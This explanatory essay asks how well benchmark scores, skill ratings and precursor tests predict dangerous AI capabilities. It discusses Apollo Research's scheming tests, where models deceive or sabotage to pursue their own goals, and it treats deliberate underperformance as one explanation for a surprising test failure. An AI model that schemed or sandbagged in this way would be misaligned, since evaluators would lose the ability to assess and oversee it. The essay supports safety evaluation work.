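A better test uses METR's time horizons, which are not an input to the index. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes 50% of the time. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models METR had measured to fit a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, then predicted the time horizons of the other 40%. The index, which combines many tests, accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for 18 individual benchmarks and 75% for GPQA Diamond, a set of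 difficult science questions. One unit of capability, roughly the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, corresponded to a time horizon about 40 times as long.

This is good evidence for the view, but Ho and colleagues chose the held-out models at random, so those models came from the same period as the ones used to fit the line. An official usually has to judge a model that is newer than any in the data.

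Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, tested that situation using 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. For each of 27 newly released models, they used five of the model's scores and data from before its release to predict its other scores. The median error was 4.83 percentage points, which is about as low as could be expected, since changing the software that runs a benchmark can move a score by more than five points. However, the predictions were best when the method used two numbers per model rather than one.

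In a smaller study, Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tasks that psychologists use to examine patients, including one in which the person has to notice that the rule for sorting cards has changed. Across ten models, the combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. But one part of the battery, a set of puzzles in which the model has to complete a pattern of pictures, had almost no correlation with that average (0.09). With so few models, the low correlation could be partly chance, but it is a warning that a strong overall result can hide an exception.

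The early evidence on hacking was limited. Ho and colleagues' data included Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, but most models scored too low on it for the fit to be very informative.

### How much the scale can be trusted

The index could predict scores even if its units had no real meaning. Epoch AI says that a rise of ten points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that these distances come from the choice of the logistic curve. A jump from 27% to 88% counts as three units only because of that curve, and a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. Ho and colleagues' own checks support this objection, since a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted their data just as well.

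For a safety decision, the ranking of models is more reliable than the distances between their scores. An official can reasonably infer that a model with a higher index will do better on most tests. It would be much riskier to set a threshold at 160 points on the assumption that going from 150 to 160 adds as much danger as going from 140 to 150.

### What a correlation of 0.73 allows

If we treat Epoch's median correlation of 0.73 as an ordinary correlation between two tests whose scores follow a bell curve, we can predict a model's score on one test from its score on the other. A model that scores two standard deviations above average on test A has an expected score on test B of 0.73 × 2, or 1.46, standard deviations above average. Actual scores will spread around this value with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.73²), or about 0.68.

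The model thus has about a 98% chance of being better than average on B, but its score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12 to 2.80 standard deviations above average. There is a one in four chance that it is less than one standard deviation above average, which would make it good at B but not exceptional.

Suppose B measures a dangerous skill, and a model becomes a concern at two standard deviations above average. About 2% of all models reach that level, compared with about 21% of models with this score on A. A model with this score is therefore roughly nine times as likely to be a concern as a model picked at random, but it is still probably below that level.

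Using more tests improves the prediction, but only to a limit. If ten tests all correlate at 0.73 with one another and with B, their average correlates with B at 0.84. A model two standard deviations above the mean on this average is expected to score 1.68 on B, with a spread of 0.54, and has a 28% chance of reaching the dangerous level. Adding more such tests cannot raise the correlation above √0.73, or 0.85. The remaining variation is specific to B or due to errors in measuring it, and the official can reduce it only by testing B itself or something closer to it.

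This gives general scores two practical uses. The first is choosing which models to test in depth. Running a realistic attack or a trial with human novices is slow and expensive, so an official who can run only a few can start with the models that rank highest overall.

The second is checking a surprising failure. Suppose the model with that ten-test average gets only an average score on the hacking puzzles. If the assumptions hold, this should happen about one time in a thousand. Poor prompting, a broken tool or deliberate underperformance is then a more likely explanation than a real gap in the model's ability, and the testers should check for these causes before reporting that the model is safe. On Thorndike's view, such a result would not be suspicious.

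Both uses depend on the new model being like the ones that produced the correlations, almost all of which were general-purpose systems. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index even if it is very capable in its own field, and it publishes a separate hacking index that includes many benchmarks the general one leaves out. For example, a model trained mainly on genetic sequences might fail at law, arithmetic and programming but still be able to design a dangerous virus. An official who used the general index for triage would put that model at the bottom of the list.

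## The view that prediction needs the list of skills a dangerous activity requires

This view starts from the dangerous activity, whereas someone using similarity or general scores starts from a test result and judges how far it generalizes. An official would ask which skills are needed to break into a company's network and take it over, how much of each is needed, and whether the model has that much. Hacking puzzles may resemble the attack but not test a skill it depends on, and a model with a high general score may still lack that skill. The model trained on genetic sequences fails at law and arithmetic, but that matters only if designing a virus requires those skills.

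A bottleneck is a skill that an activity can't succeed without, however strong the other skills are. A triathlete who can't swim won't finish the race, even if they cycle fast. Statisticians call skills compensatory when strength in one can make up for weakness in another. A decathlete's score is the sum of their points from ten events, so a great long jump can make up for a poor shot put.

Suppose an activity uses four skills. Model A has levels 5, 5, 5 and 1, and model B has level 3 in all four. If strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another, A is more dangerous, because its average is 4 and B's is 3. But if the activity requires at least level 3 in every skill, only B can do it.

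Bottlenecks can also make progress look sudden. If the developer raises A's weakest skill from 1 to 3, A's average rises only from 4 to 4.5, but A can now do the whole activity. Raising one of A's other skills by the same amount would have raised the average equally without making A more dangerous.

Whether a task requires a skill depends on the route taken to complete it. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, an analysis from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives the hypothetical example of a question about the distance between two remote villages. Answering it seems to require careful reading and a good deal of mathematics, because the solver has to find angles and distances in several documents and allow for the curvature of the earth. But someone who already knows the distance needs neither skill. The official therefore needs a list of skills for each route an attacker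 might take.

### Rating tasks by what they demand

Singley and Anderson listed the rules needed for three text editors, but their list was no use for any other task. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list that should work for any task a model can do in text. The method is called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels".

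Eleven of the 18 scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and working out what other people believe. Five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it, which can make the question harder without requiring more skill. A separate figure measures how hard the answer is to guess.

Each scale runs from 0, for a task that does not need the skill, to "5+". On most of the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, an undergraduate degree and graduate study. To make the scales comparable, Zhou and colleagues used the rule of thumb that about one person in 10^(L − 1) can answer a question at level L. By this rule, nearly everyone can answer a question at level 1, one person in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. They leave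 checking these proportions on real people to later work.

OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. On a sample of 900 ratings, its agreement with five human raters averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good. All five raters co-wrote the paper, so outsiders might read the scales differently.

The ratings show that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to the skills it requires. Zhou and colleagues checked whether each benchmark covered a wide range of levels on the skills it was meant to test and required only low levels of other skills. None of the 20 met both conditions. One benchmark of medical calculation, for example, depended mainly on the ability to pick out details from a long text.

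To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues' 2025 preprint takes the questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other, finds the model's success rate at each level of demand, and fits an S-shaped curve. The ability is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding many more level-5 questions would push that percentage below 40 but leave the ability at 4.3. Unlike a model's place on the Epoch index, its ability also stays the same when researchers add other models to the comparison.

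### A small example

In a hypothetical example from the preprint, a model has four abilities, at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands them at levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The skill names below are invented. The last row applies the logistic curve σ from the Epoch index to the gap between ability and demand.

| | Expression | Logic | Science | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
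| Task's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Ability minus demand | 1 | −2 | 3 | 2 |
| Chance of meeting this demand | 73% | 12% | 95% | 88% |

The model has more than enough of three skills and too little logic. Its chance of success depends on how far the skills compensate for one another. The ordinary average of the four chances, which lets strength in science make up for weakness in logic, is 67%. The geometric mean, the fourth root of their product, gives more weight to the weakest skill and comes to 52%. If logic is a strict bottleneck, the chance of success can't exceed the chance for logic alone, which is 12%.

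Zhou and colleagues tried this on real questions, using all 18 scales and the figure for guessing. A rule between the ordinary average and the geometric mean best separated successes from failures, though all three rules performed similarly. This suggests that the skills partly compensate for one another. But the comparison doesn't test for strict bottlenecks, because with so many scales, one low chance lowers even the geometric mean only a little. A model with a 95% chance on 17 demands and a 12% chance on the eighteenth would still get a forecast of 85% from the geometric mean.

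Real benchmarks show the same pattern as the small example. One model in the study, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. It took two benchmarks that are both presented as tests of mathematical reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that typically require levels 2, 1 and 0 of those abilities respectively, it scored 90.5%. On the hard version of OlymMATH, whose olympiad problems require about level 4 and sometimes 5, it scored 13.3%.

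The model did slightly worse on the science questions in GPQA (59.1%) than on the easy version of OlymMATH (61.8%), even though GPQA demands less reasoning. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the scientific knowledge GPQA requires. Ability far above what a task demands is of little use for that task. They point out that if the model's quantitative reasoning dropped from 4.5 to 3, its GSM8K score would hardly change, but a drop to 1 would make the score collapse.

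### Does a list predict better than one number?

For their main forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical predictor on the successes and failures of each of 15 models, instead of using a fixed formula. Each predictor received the ratings of each question but not its text, so it had to learn which demands the model could not meet.

They report AUROC, the probability that the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The table gives averages across the models, with more weight on the stronger ones. "New tasks" and "new benchmarks" are ones the researchers left out when training the predictor.

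| What the predictor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full set of ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The text of the question, read by a language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| One overall rating of difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The full set of ratings did best on unfamiliar material, where the official most needs help. On new benchmarks, its predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by about four percentage points on average. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy. This appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, so it does not mean that 88% of forecasts on new tasks were right.

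The bottom row comes closest to comparing the list of skills with a single dimension. The list predicts better by about 0.11 on familiar and new tasks, but by only 0.05 on new benchmarks. Some of what the predictor learned from the detailed ratings was evidently specific to the benchmarks it had seen. A predictor with only the six most useful ratings scored 0.74 on new benchmarks, almost as well as the full set. So the list improves somewhat on a general measure of difficulty, but the advantage shrinks as the task becomes less familiar, and a dangerous activity is likely to be less familiar than any benchmark.

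The forecasts were also poor for the strongest model. On new benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.83 for GPT-4o but 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, which had the highest overall score of the 15 models. Zhou and colleagues blame a shortage of very hard questions, since a predictor can't learn where a model fails if the model seldom fails. The problem has grown since then. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* covers 21 models and finds that on every group of scales, at least one model has passed level 5. No question in the set is rated above 5, so the best models' scores are extrapolations.

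Another argument for a list does not depend on these forecasts. In an essay urging others to adopt the method, the ADeLe Team points out that factor analysis finds only abilities on which models differ, so it misses any skill that every model has or every model lacks. Suppose an attack requires recovering from one's own mistakes over many hours, and no model so far can do this. Any general factor will leave out this skill, even though the lack of it is what prevents the attack. When a new training method gives a model this skill, the danger rises sharply, but the general score may hardly change.

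Zhou and colleagues think that their reasoning scales would have barely distinguished between the models that were common until 2024. The scales became informative once developers trained models to reason at length before answering. A list of skills based on the earlier models' scores might have left those scales out.

But a list written in advance can miss things. ADeLe covers only text, and its question set was not designed for models that use tools and act over many steps, as they would in an attack on a network. Its estimates can also attribute a failure to the wrong skill. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* gives the example of a question that demands level 4 in mathematics and level 3 in natural science. A model with an ability of 6 in mathematics and 1 in natural science will probably fail for lack of science. Because mathematics is the higher demand, the method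 counts the failure against the model's mathematics and ignores it when estimating the model's science. If natural science were the bottleneck for a dangerous activity, this error would hide it.

### Precursor tests

Safety researchers apply the same view when they use precursor tests, which measure a component skill to give warning before the dangerous capability appears. Like the proxy tasks in a safety case, a precursor test must test something the dangerous activity requires. Models must also tend to acquire that skill before the other things the activity requires, or the warning will come too late.

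Companies often name precursors in their safety policies. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) examines whether two of them predicted scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals of its own. In May 2024, Apollo built tests of two skills it thought scheming would require and used them to assess GPT-4o. In December 2024, it published tests of scheming itself. In July 2025, it checked whether results on the earlier tests predicted results on the later ones.

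One of the two skills was self-reasoning, the ability to reason about oneself and one's situation while doing a job. In one task, a filter altered what the model wrote, and the model had to detect this and deal with the filter before it could finish. The other skill was applied theory of mind, which means keeping track of what someone else knows and acting on it. For example, a model had to organise a party without letting the user learn the news that the party was meant to reveal.

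In the scheming tests, the model received a goal and then discovered that its developers or users wanted something else. Apollo recorded whether it used deception or sabotage to pursue its original goal. All the tests had easy, medium and hard versions, with more hints in the easier ones. Apollo ran 22 models 100 times on each test and recorded how often they succeeded.

It first compared both sets of scores with an index of general capability. The precursor scores correlated with the index at 0.816, while the scheming scores correlated at 0.412, which was not statistically significant. Squaring these correlations, general capability accounted for about 67% of the variation in the precursor scores and 17% in the scheming scores. An official could therefore have learned much of what the precursor tests showed from a general index, even though the tests were meant to pick out two particular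 skills.

The difference between the two correlations is less certain than it looks. With 22 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.42 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so 0.412 falls just short. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 0.7.

Next, Apollo looked for warning thresholds that would let evaluators say, for example, "no model that scores below 0.3 on the precursor tests scores above 0.1 on scheming". A miss is a model that scores below the precursor threshold but exceeds the scheming threshold. A false alarm is a model that reaches the precursor threshold but not the scheming one. At each level of difficulty, Apollo tried all 100 pairings of ten precursor thresholds with ten scheming thresholds.

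Some pairs produced few misses, but often for a nearly trivial reason, such as a scheming threshold of 0.85. For the precursor tests to give a useful warning, a model should reach, say, 0.4 on them before it reaches 0.4 on scheming. Many of the pairs that should have given such a warning had misses. Apollo judged the error rates "unacceptably bad for high-risk cases".

The results depended on the difficulty of the tests. If models develop precursor skills before they can scheme, precursor scores should generally be higher than scheming scores. They mostly were in the easy and medium versions, but not in the hard ones. Apollo also fitted a straight line to predict scheming scores from precursor scores, but the fit was poor. The easy precursor tests were of some use as predictors, while the hard ones were either uninformative or misleading. Even this overstates how useful the tests would have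 been to an evaluator in 2024, who could not have known which versions would work best. Apollo could see that only afterwards.

### What went wrong

Apollo calls this a small piece of evidence and says its analysis was less rigorous than a published paper would be. The analysis covers one company's tests of two skills. Other precursors might be better predictors, particularly where the dangerous activity is easier to define.

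Another flaw in the hard precursor tests was that many required a single unexpected insight, such as realising that something was changing the model's own output. Models rarely encounter this situation, so even very capable ones did not check for it and scored zero. Scheming does not require that insight, so failing such a test is no evidence that a model cannot scheme. The easy versions gave the insight in a hint, so the score depended more on whether the model could do the rest of the task.

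The scheming tests also mixed ability with inclination, so a model that can scheme but chooses not to would get a low score. Apollo notes that this would weaken the correlation with general capability. It would also produce false alarms, because such a model would do well on the precursor tests and poorly on scheming. This may also help explain why the easy versions fitted better, since their instructions pushed the model hard towards its goal, which probably reduced differences in inclination.

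Inclination does not explain the misses, however, because a model that schemes successfully is both able and willing to scheme. If it scored low on the precursor tests, either those tests failed to bring out the skill or scheming did not need it. The badly designed hard items may explain many of these cases, but Apollo also found that the medium versions predicted less well than the easy ones. The back-test is good evidence that these precursor tests failed, and weaker evidence about precursor tests in general. It does show that testing for a skill can predict scheming poorly even when the skill seems obviously necessary.

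### Testing the target directly

Apollo concluded that evaluators should measure the dangerous capability directly wherever they can, and should settle for a precursor only after trying to build a direct test. A direct test does not rely on a theory about which skills are necessary. It also shows whether the model can combine its skills, which matters most in long activities, where small chances of failure at each step compound.

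The main reply is that a direct test may come too late. It gives a clear positive result only once a model has the capability, and by then the developer may be weeks from release and need safeguards that take months to build. Apollo itself says precursor tests are worth building because decision-makers need time to prepare. It also accepts that a direct test is not always possible. In biology, the nearest equivalent may be a slow and costly trial with human participants.

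This reply shows that officials need an early warning, but not that precursor tests provide one. If an official runs the direct test sooner because of a high precursor score, a false alarm wastes some time and money. But skipping the direct test because of a low score could mean releasing a dangerous model if the precursor test missed the danger. Apollo's results are a strong reason not to skip the direct test on that basis.

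Evaluators may get some warning from the direct test by making it easier. They can give the model hints, or do one of the steps for it, and see whether it can do the rest. In Apollo's scheming tests, scores were higher on the easy version than on the medium one in 55% of comparisons, lower in 8%, and tied in the rest. If models generally succeed with help before they succeed alone, success with hints would be a warning based on a test of the whole activity. Evaluators could then remove the hints one at a time to find the bottleneck, which would be where the model still needs a hint.

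## Why model scores rise together: one ability or training for everything

Each new generation of AI models tends to beat the last on nearly every benchmark. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI describes two worlds in which this would happen. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving one doesn't improve the others. Developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

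AI systems' abilities have sometimes been limited to the task they were trained on and sometimes extended beyond it. DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word in text from the web, yet they beat specialised systems at many language tasks. Developers now train their models on a huge range of tasks, so it is unclear how much of the improvement on each task comes from training on the others.

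The answer matters most for a dangerous skill that nobody has tested. Suppose a new model beats its predecessor on 30 benchmarks, none related to sabotaging a power grid. In the deep world, it is almost certainly better at sabotage too. In the contingent world, it is better only if its training included something related, and developers have little commercial reason to train for sabotage. In that world, the general score would predict all 30 skills in the table well, because developers work on all of them, but it would fail to predict the skill that worries the official. It could also miss a model trained only for sabotage, just as it could miss one trained only on genetic sequences.

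### Why benchmark tables look the same in both worlds

Suppose that law and chemistry are skills with nothing in common. Developers release models for six years and work on both skills, so the average score on each rises by ten points a year. Within any one year, scores on each skill have a standard deviation of ten points, and a model that is good at law is no more likely than another to be good at chemistry.

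Across all six years, the two scores still correlate at 0.74. The yearly rise contributes about 292 to each score's variance, and the two skills share all of it. Differences within a year add another 100 that they don't share, so the correlation is 292 divided by 392, or 0.74. This is about as high as the average correlation that Ilić and Gignac found between real tests, even though the example includes no general ability. A factor analysis would still find a strong general factor, but that factor would reflect only when the models were released.

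Differences in developers' budgets could have the same effect within a single year.

Burnham looked for a clue in the variation that the general dimension does not explain. Epoch's principal component analysis found a second component, much smaller than the first. Models score high on it if they are good at operating a computer and doing simulated office work but comparatively poor at vision and at a set of very hard mathematics problems. Burnham named it "Claudiness" after a colleague recognized this combination as Claude's. The five models that scored highest on it all came from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI.

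In a purely deep world, what remains after removing general ability should be noise, unrelated to any company's priorities. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Burnham takes this as only weak evidence for the contingent world, because the remaining component was barely distinguishable from what random data would produce. The result would also fit a world in which general ability accounts for most of the scores and each company adds a few points in the areas it favours.

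Burnham finds the developers' spending more persuasive. They pay heavily for specialised training material, such as practice environments for particular industries, which would make little sense if general ability were enough for every industry. But the spending isn't proof, because training in those environments might improve other skills too.

### Removing the effects of time and size

If the correlations come only from developers improving everything year by year, as in the law and chemistry example, they should disappear once we control for release date.

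Zhu tried this on a leaderboard as it stood in July 2026, with 421 model configurations and 12 benchmarks. A configuration is a model at one setting of reasoning effort, so some models appear several times. The main tests used the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Zhu extracted three factors, and the first explained 74.5% of the common variance (the variation that the benchmarks share). Release date accounted for about half of the differences between models on this factor.

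Zhu then predicted every score from the model's release date, subtracted the prediction and analysed what was left. The first factor's share fell to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 percentage points was just under the 15 points that Zhu had set in advance as the threshold for a substantial effect, but the data are compatible with anything from a slight rise to a drop of 33 points. When Zhu counted each model only once, the drop was 24 points.

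In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer made a similar adjustment to the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. Subtracting a straight-line trend lowered the first component's share of the variation from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71. Every correlation remained positive. Time therefore explains some of the pattern, but real scores differ greatly from the law and chemistry example.

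Models released in the same month can still differ greatly in size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examined the scores of 4,395 open models of known size on 19 sets of multiple-choice questions. The average rank correlation between scores on different sets was 0.64. Kearns then predicted each score from the model's number of parameters, the adjustable values inside it, and correlated the prediction errors, which lowered the average to 0.48.

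Kearns draws a stronger conclusion, that the general factor in earlier studies is a proxy for size. A standard factor analysis of the 19 sets gave one dominant factor with 72% of the common variance. Kearns's preferred analysis, which includes size and replaces straight-line relationships with S-shaped ones, gave three main factors with 41%, 36% and 14%. But Kearns also tried the S-shaped version without size, and the three factors had 41%, 37% and 14%. So the change of shape broke up the dominant factor, and including size barely changed the split. The fall in the correlation from 0.64 to 0.48 is better evidence that size matters, but three quarters of the correlation remains.

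Adjusting for release date and model size cannot show whether scores rise together because of a single general ability or because developers train models for everything. A general ability would also increase with time and size, so the adjustment would remove part of it along with any coincidental correlation. If there is no such ability, the remaining correlation could come from differences in budget or training data that neither release date nor size captures.

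Zhu also tested whether the general dimension is enough to predict scores. Four of the 12 benchmarks were "economic", meaning they imitate paid work or long tasks with software tools. After the adjustment for release date, these four did not form a factor of their own under the rule Zhu set beforehand. Zhu then hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. A simple average of the others accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81%.

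Those figures come from linear methods, which fitted best. With tree-based methods, the simple average did better than the three factors. The linear methods also predicted the eight other benchmarks slightly better with three factors than with one average, so whatever the average misses is not limited to economic work.

An official could reasonably use one number for tests like these and expect a small gain from using more numbers. But the remaining 11 benchmarks always included some similar to the hidden one, including the other economic ones. Zhu's test did not cover the harder problem of predicting a skill unlike any in the table.

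### Correlations among models of the same generation

Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened as models have become more specialised. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. The share fell to 80% among seven models from the following six months, and to 64% among four later models, released after developers began training models to reason at length before answering.

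These groups are too small to support the argument. Random scores for four models on four unrelated tests would typically give a first component that explains about 60% of the variance. When Krakauer added the models one by one to a single growing set instead of separating them by era, the first component's share on the same four benchmarks never fell below 90%.

Correlations can also fall among recent models when the relationship between the skills has not changed at all. Height is a good predictor of success at basketball in the general population, but a poor one among professional players, nearly all of whom are tall. Statisticians call this range restriction. If tests A and B correlate at r across all models, and a narrower group of models has u times the original spread of scores on A, the correlation in that group is

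r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²).

This result comes from splitting the variance of B into two parts, with both tests scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Test A predicts a part equal to r², and the remainder is 1 − r². In the narrower group, the predicted part shrinks to u²r² and the remainder stays the same. The new correlation is the square root of the predicted part's share of the total.

Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.73 across hundreds of models. If this year's leading models had 30% of the original spread, the predicted variance would fall from 0.533 to 0.048, while the unpredicted variance would stay at 0.467. The predicted part would then be 9% of the total, and the correlation would be about 0.31. With half of the original spread, the correlation would be 0.47.

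The formula assumes that the narrower group was chosen by its scores on A alone, that A and B have a straight-line relationship, and that scores scatter equally around the line at every level. Real groups of leading models meet these conditions only roughly. Officials pick the models by release date or overall strength rather than by a single test, and the scatter shrinks as scores approach 100%.

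Despite the lower correlation, the official's forecast of B is as accurate in points as before, because the remainder is the same size. But A is a much worse guide to which of this year's models is best at B. Across all models, a model that scored two standard deviations above average on A was roughly nine times as likely as usual to score equally high on B. Within the narrower group, where the correlation is 0.31, such a model is only about three times as likely to do so. A general score is therefore useful for telling this year's models from those of three years ago, but much less useful for identifying the most dangerous of five models released this autumn.

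### Where the common factor is weaker

Scores on robotics and spatial benchmarks correlate less with each other than scores on most text benchmarks do. *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026) compared 51 models on 12 such benchmarks, which test skills like pointing to an object in a picture or judging which of two things is closer. The correlations were all positive but averaged only 0.49, and the first component accounted for 55% of the variation.

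That component nevertheless correlated at 0.95 with the models' performance on nine benchmarks unrelated to robotics, so it was almost the same thing as general ability. When Navasardyan and Davtyan removed the effect of general performance, the average correlation between the 12 benchmarks halved to 0.25. A general score therefore predicts spatial skills, but less well than it predicts text skills.

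Correlations are lowest in tests of safe behaviour. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models that had completed three of its safety benchmarks for agents. In R-Judge, the model reads records of what an agent did and decides whether it was unsafe. InjecAgent measures whether an agent resists malicious instructions hidden in the material it works with, and AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task it will carry out. The median correlation between the scores was 0.22, and the analysis found no common factor stronger than random data would be expected to produce.

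Dangerous skills may still be related despite this, because a model can earn a good safety score on AgentHarm either by refusing a harmful task or by being unable to do it. AgentHarm records refusals separately, but the safety score does not take them into account. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest models in the group, had the best safety score. The same model was the worst at recognising harmless records in R-Judge, where it accepted only 4% of them. Where the score depended more on skill, results rose together again. The models' general knowledge correlated at 0.60 with their success at simulated customer service.

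Wang and colleagues' results also show that a small sample can mislead. Among their first seven models, one R-Judge score and the AgentHarm score correlated at −0.64, as though improving one kind of safety worsened the other, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02.

### Training on one subject and testing on others

Some experiments train copies of one base model on different subjects and test each copy on all of them. This gives more direct evidence of how far skills transfer than correlations among finished models' scores, which cannot settle the question.

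Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter model only on mathematics problems. Some copies learned by imitating a stronger model's worked solutions. Another learned by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries to solve problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The table compares the reinforcement-learning copy with the better of the imitation-trained copies, judged by mathematics scores. Each figure is an average of four benchmarks.

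| | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks needing little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| After imitating solutions | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised scores on all three groups of tasks. Imitation improved reasoning but more than halved the average score on tasks such as following instructions and answering questions about a conversation. Huan and colleagues found a similar division among more than 20 publicly available models. Most models that had become good at mathematics had not become better at everything else, and training method was the most consistent predictor of which ones had.

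This is much wider transfer than psychologists have found from brain training in people, but it was very uneven. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the score on a planning benchmark rose from 10.7 to 65.4, while the score on a set of medical exam questions rose only from 37.6 to 40.2. Imitation raised the planning score to 68.6. The base model could probably already do much of the planning but had not been reasoning through the questions or giving its answers in the required form. It seems unlikely that either copy learned to plan from algebra.

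How much training in one subject raises scores in another also depends on the subject tested. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, used reinforcement learning to train copies of two base models, each copy on 3,000 problems from one of six subjects. Scores in mathematics, programming and science improved readily after training in other subjects, while scores in logic puzzles, reading tables and predicting the output of a program improved mainly after training in the same subject.

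Cheng and colleagues suggest that this depends on pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. The base models had seen a lot of mathematics, programming and science, so almost any practice at reasoning helped them use what they knew. They had seen much less of the other three subjects and had to learn them.

Transfer was also weakest on the hardest tasks. Training in other subjects raised scores on easy mathematics and programming tests, but it helped much less with contest mathematics and harder programming problems, and had almost no effect on the abstract grid puzzles in ARC-AGI. Narrower training could even lower scores in other subjects. A copy trained mostly on hard mathematics problems scored 5.9 points higher on a mathematics contest than a copy trained on mathematics of all levels, but 9.2 points lower on a simple programming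 test. The weak transfer to hard tasks is awkward for an official, because the dangerous activities of most concern are likely to be hard.

Comparing models from different research groups shows how misleading it can be to infer ability in one subject from ability in another. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 32-billion-parameter model trained mainly on mathematics, scored 47.5% on a mathematics contest, while Cheng and colleagues' model of the same size, trained on all six subjects, scored 34.9%. On zebra puzzles, which involve working out from clues who lives in which house, Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 0.5% and Cheng and colleagues' model scored 45.2%. The latter had been trained on such puzzles, and Open-Reasoner-Zero's low score may partly reflect answers in the wrong format. Even so, using the mathematics scores to predict which model was better at logic puzzles would have given the wrong answer.

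Most dangerous activities would require a model to act over many steps, not just answer questions. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to act in one simulated environment and tested it in three others. In their early experiments, the model improved in the training environment but got worse in unfamiliar ones. Adding a stage of training on example solutions preserved performance in the environments the examples covered, but performance in the others fell sharply. In this respect, the results fit the view that scores rise together because models are trained for everything better than the view that they rise because of one shared ability.

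It was not obvious from the environments' descriptions which ones would help with which others. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, prepared the model better for a simulated laboratory than training in a simulated household did, even though the household and the laboratory both involved finding and using objects. Practice seemed to transfer best from environments that gave the model more information to sort through and required longer plans.

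This pattern comes from only four environments and could be a coincidence, so Liu and colleagues tested part of it directly. When they added irrelevant details to what the model saw during training, without changing the task, its performance in other environments improved. Thorndike would have called the ability to ignore irrelevant details an identical element. An official who compared only the subject matter of two tasks would have missed this shared ability.

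Training gains can also transfer more in one direction than in the other. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, with training on open-ended requests, where a second AI model grades the responses. Training on ordinary chat requests improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Training with checkable answers improved open-ended work much less, and those gains levelled off whatever prompts were used. An official who sees a model improve at mathematics therefore cannot assume that its developer trained it on mathematics, or that it has improved equally at tasks with no single right answer.

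All these experiments added a small amount of training to models that had already been trained on a large part of the web, and the models were far smaller than today's leading ones. The experiments do not show how skills support one another during pretraining, where most of a model's knowledge comes from. If Cheng and colleagues are right about the role of pretraining, an official should ask how much the web contains about a dangerous skill. A skill that people have described in detail may improve when a developer trains a model for something else, while one that people rarely write down may need its own training.

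### Where Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from

People have written a great deal about hacking, and an enormous amount of the code that hackers attack is public. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for its strong hacking skills, which "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

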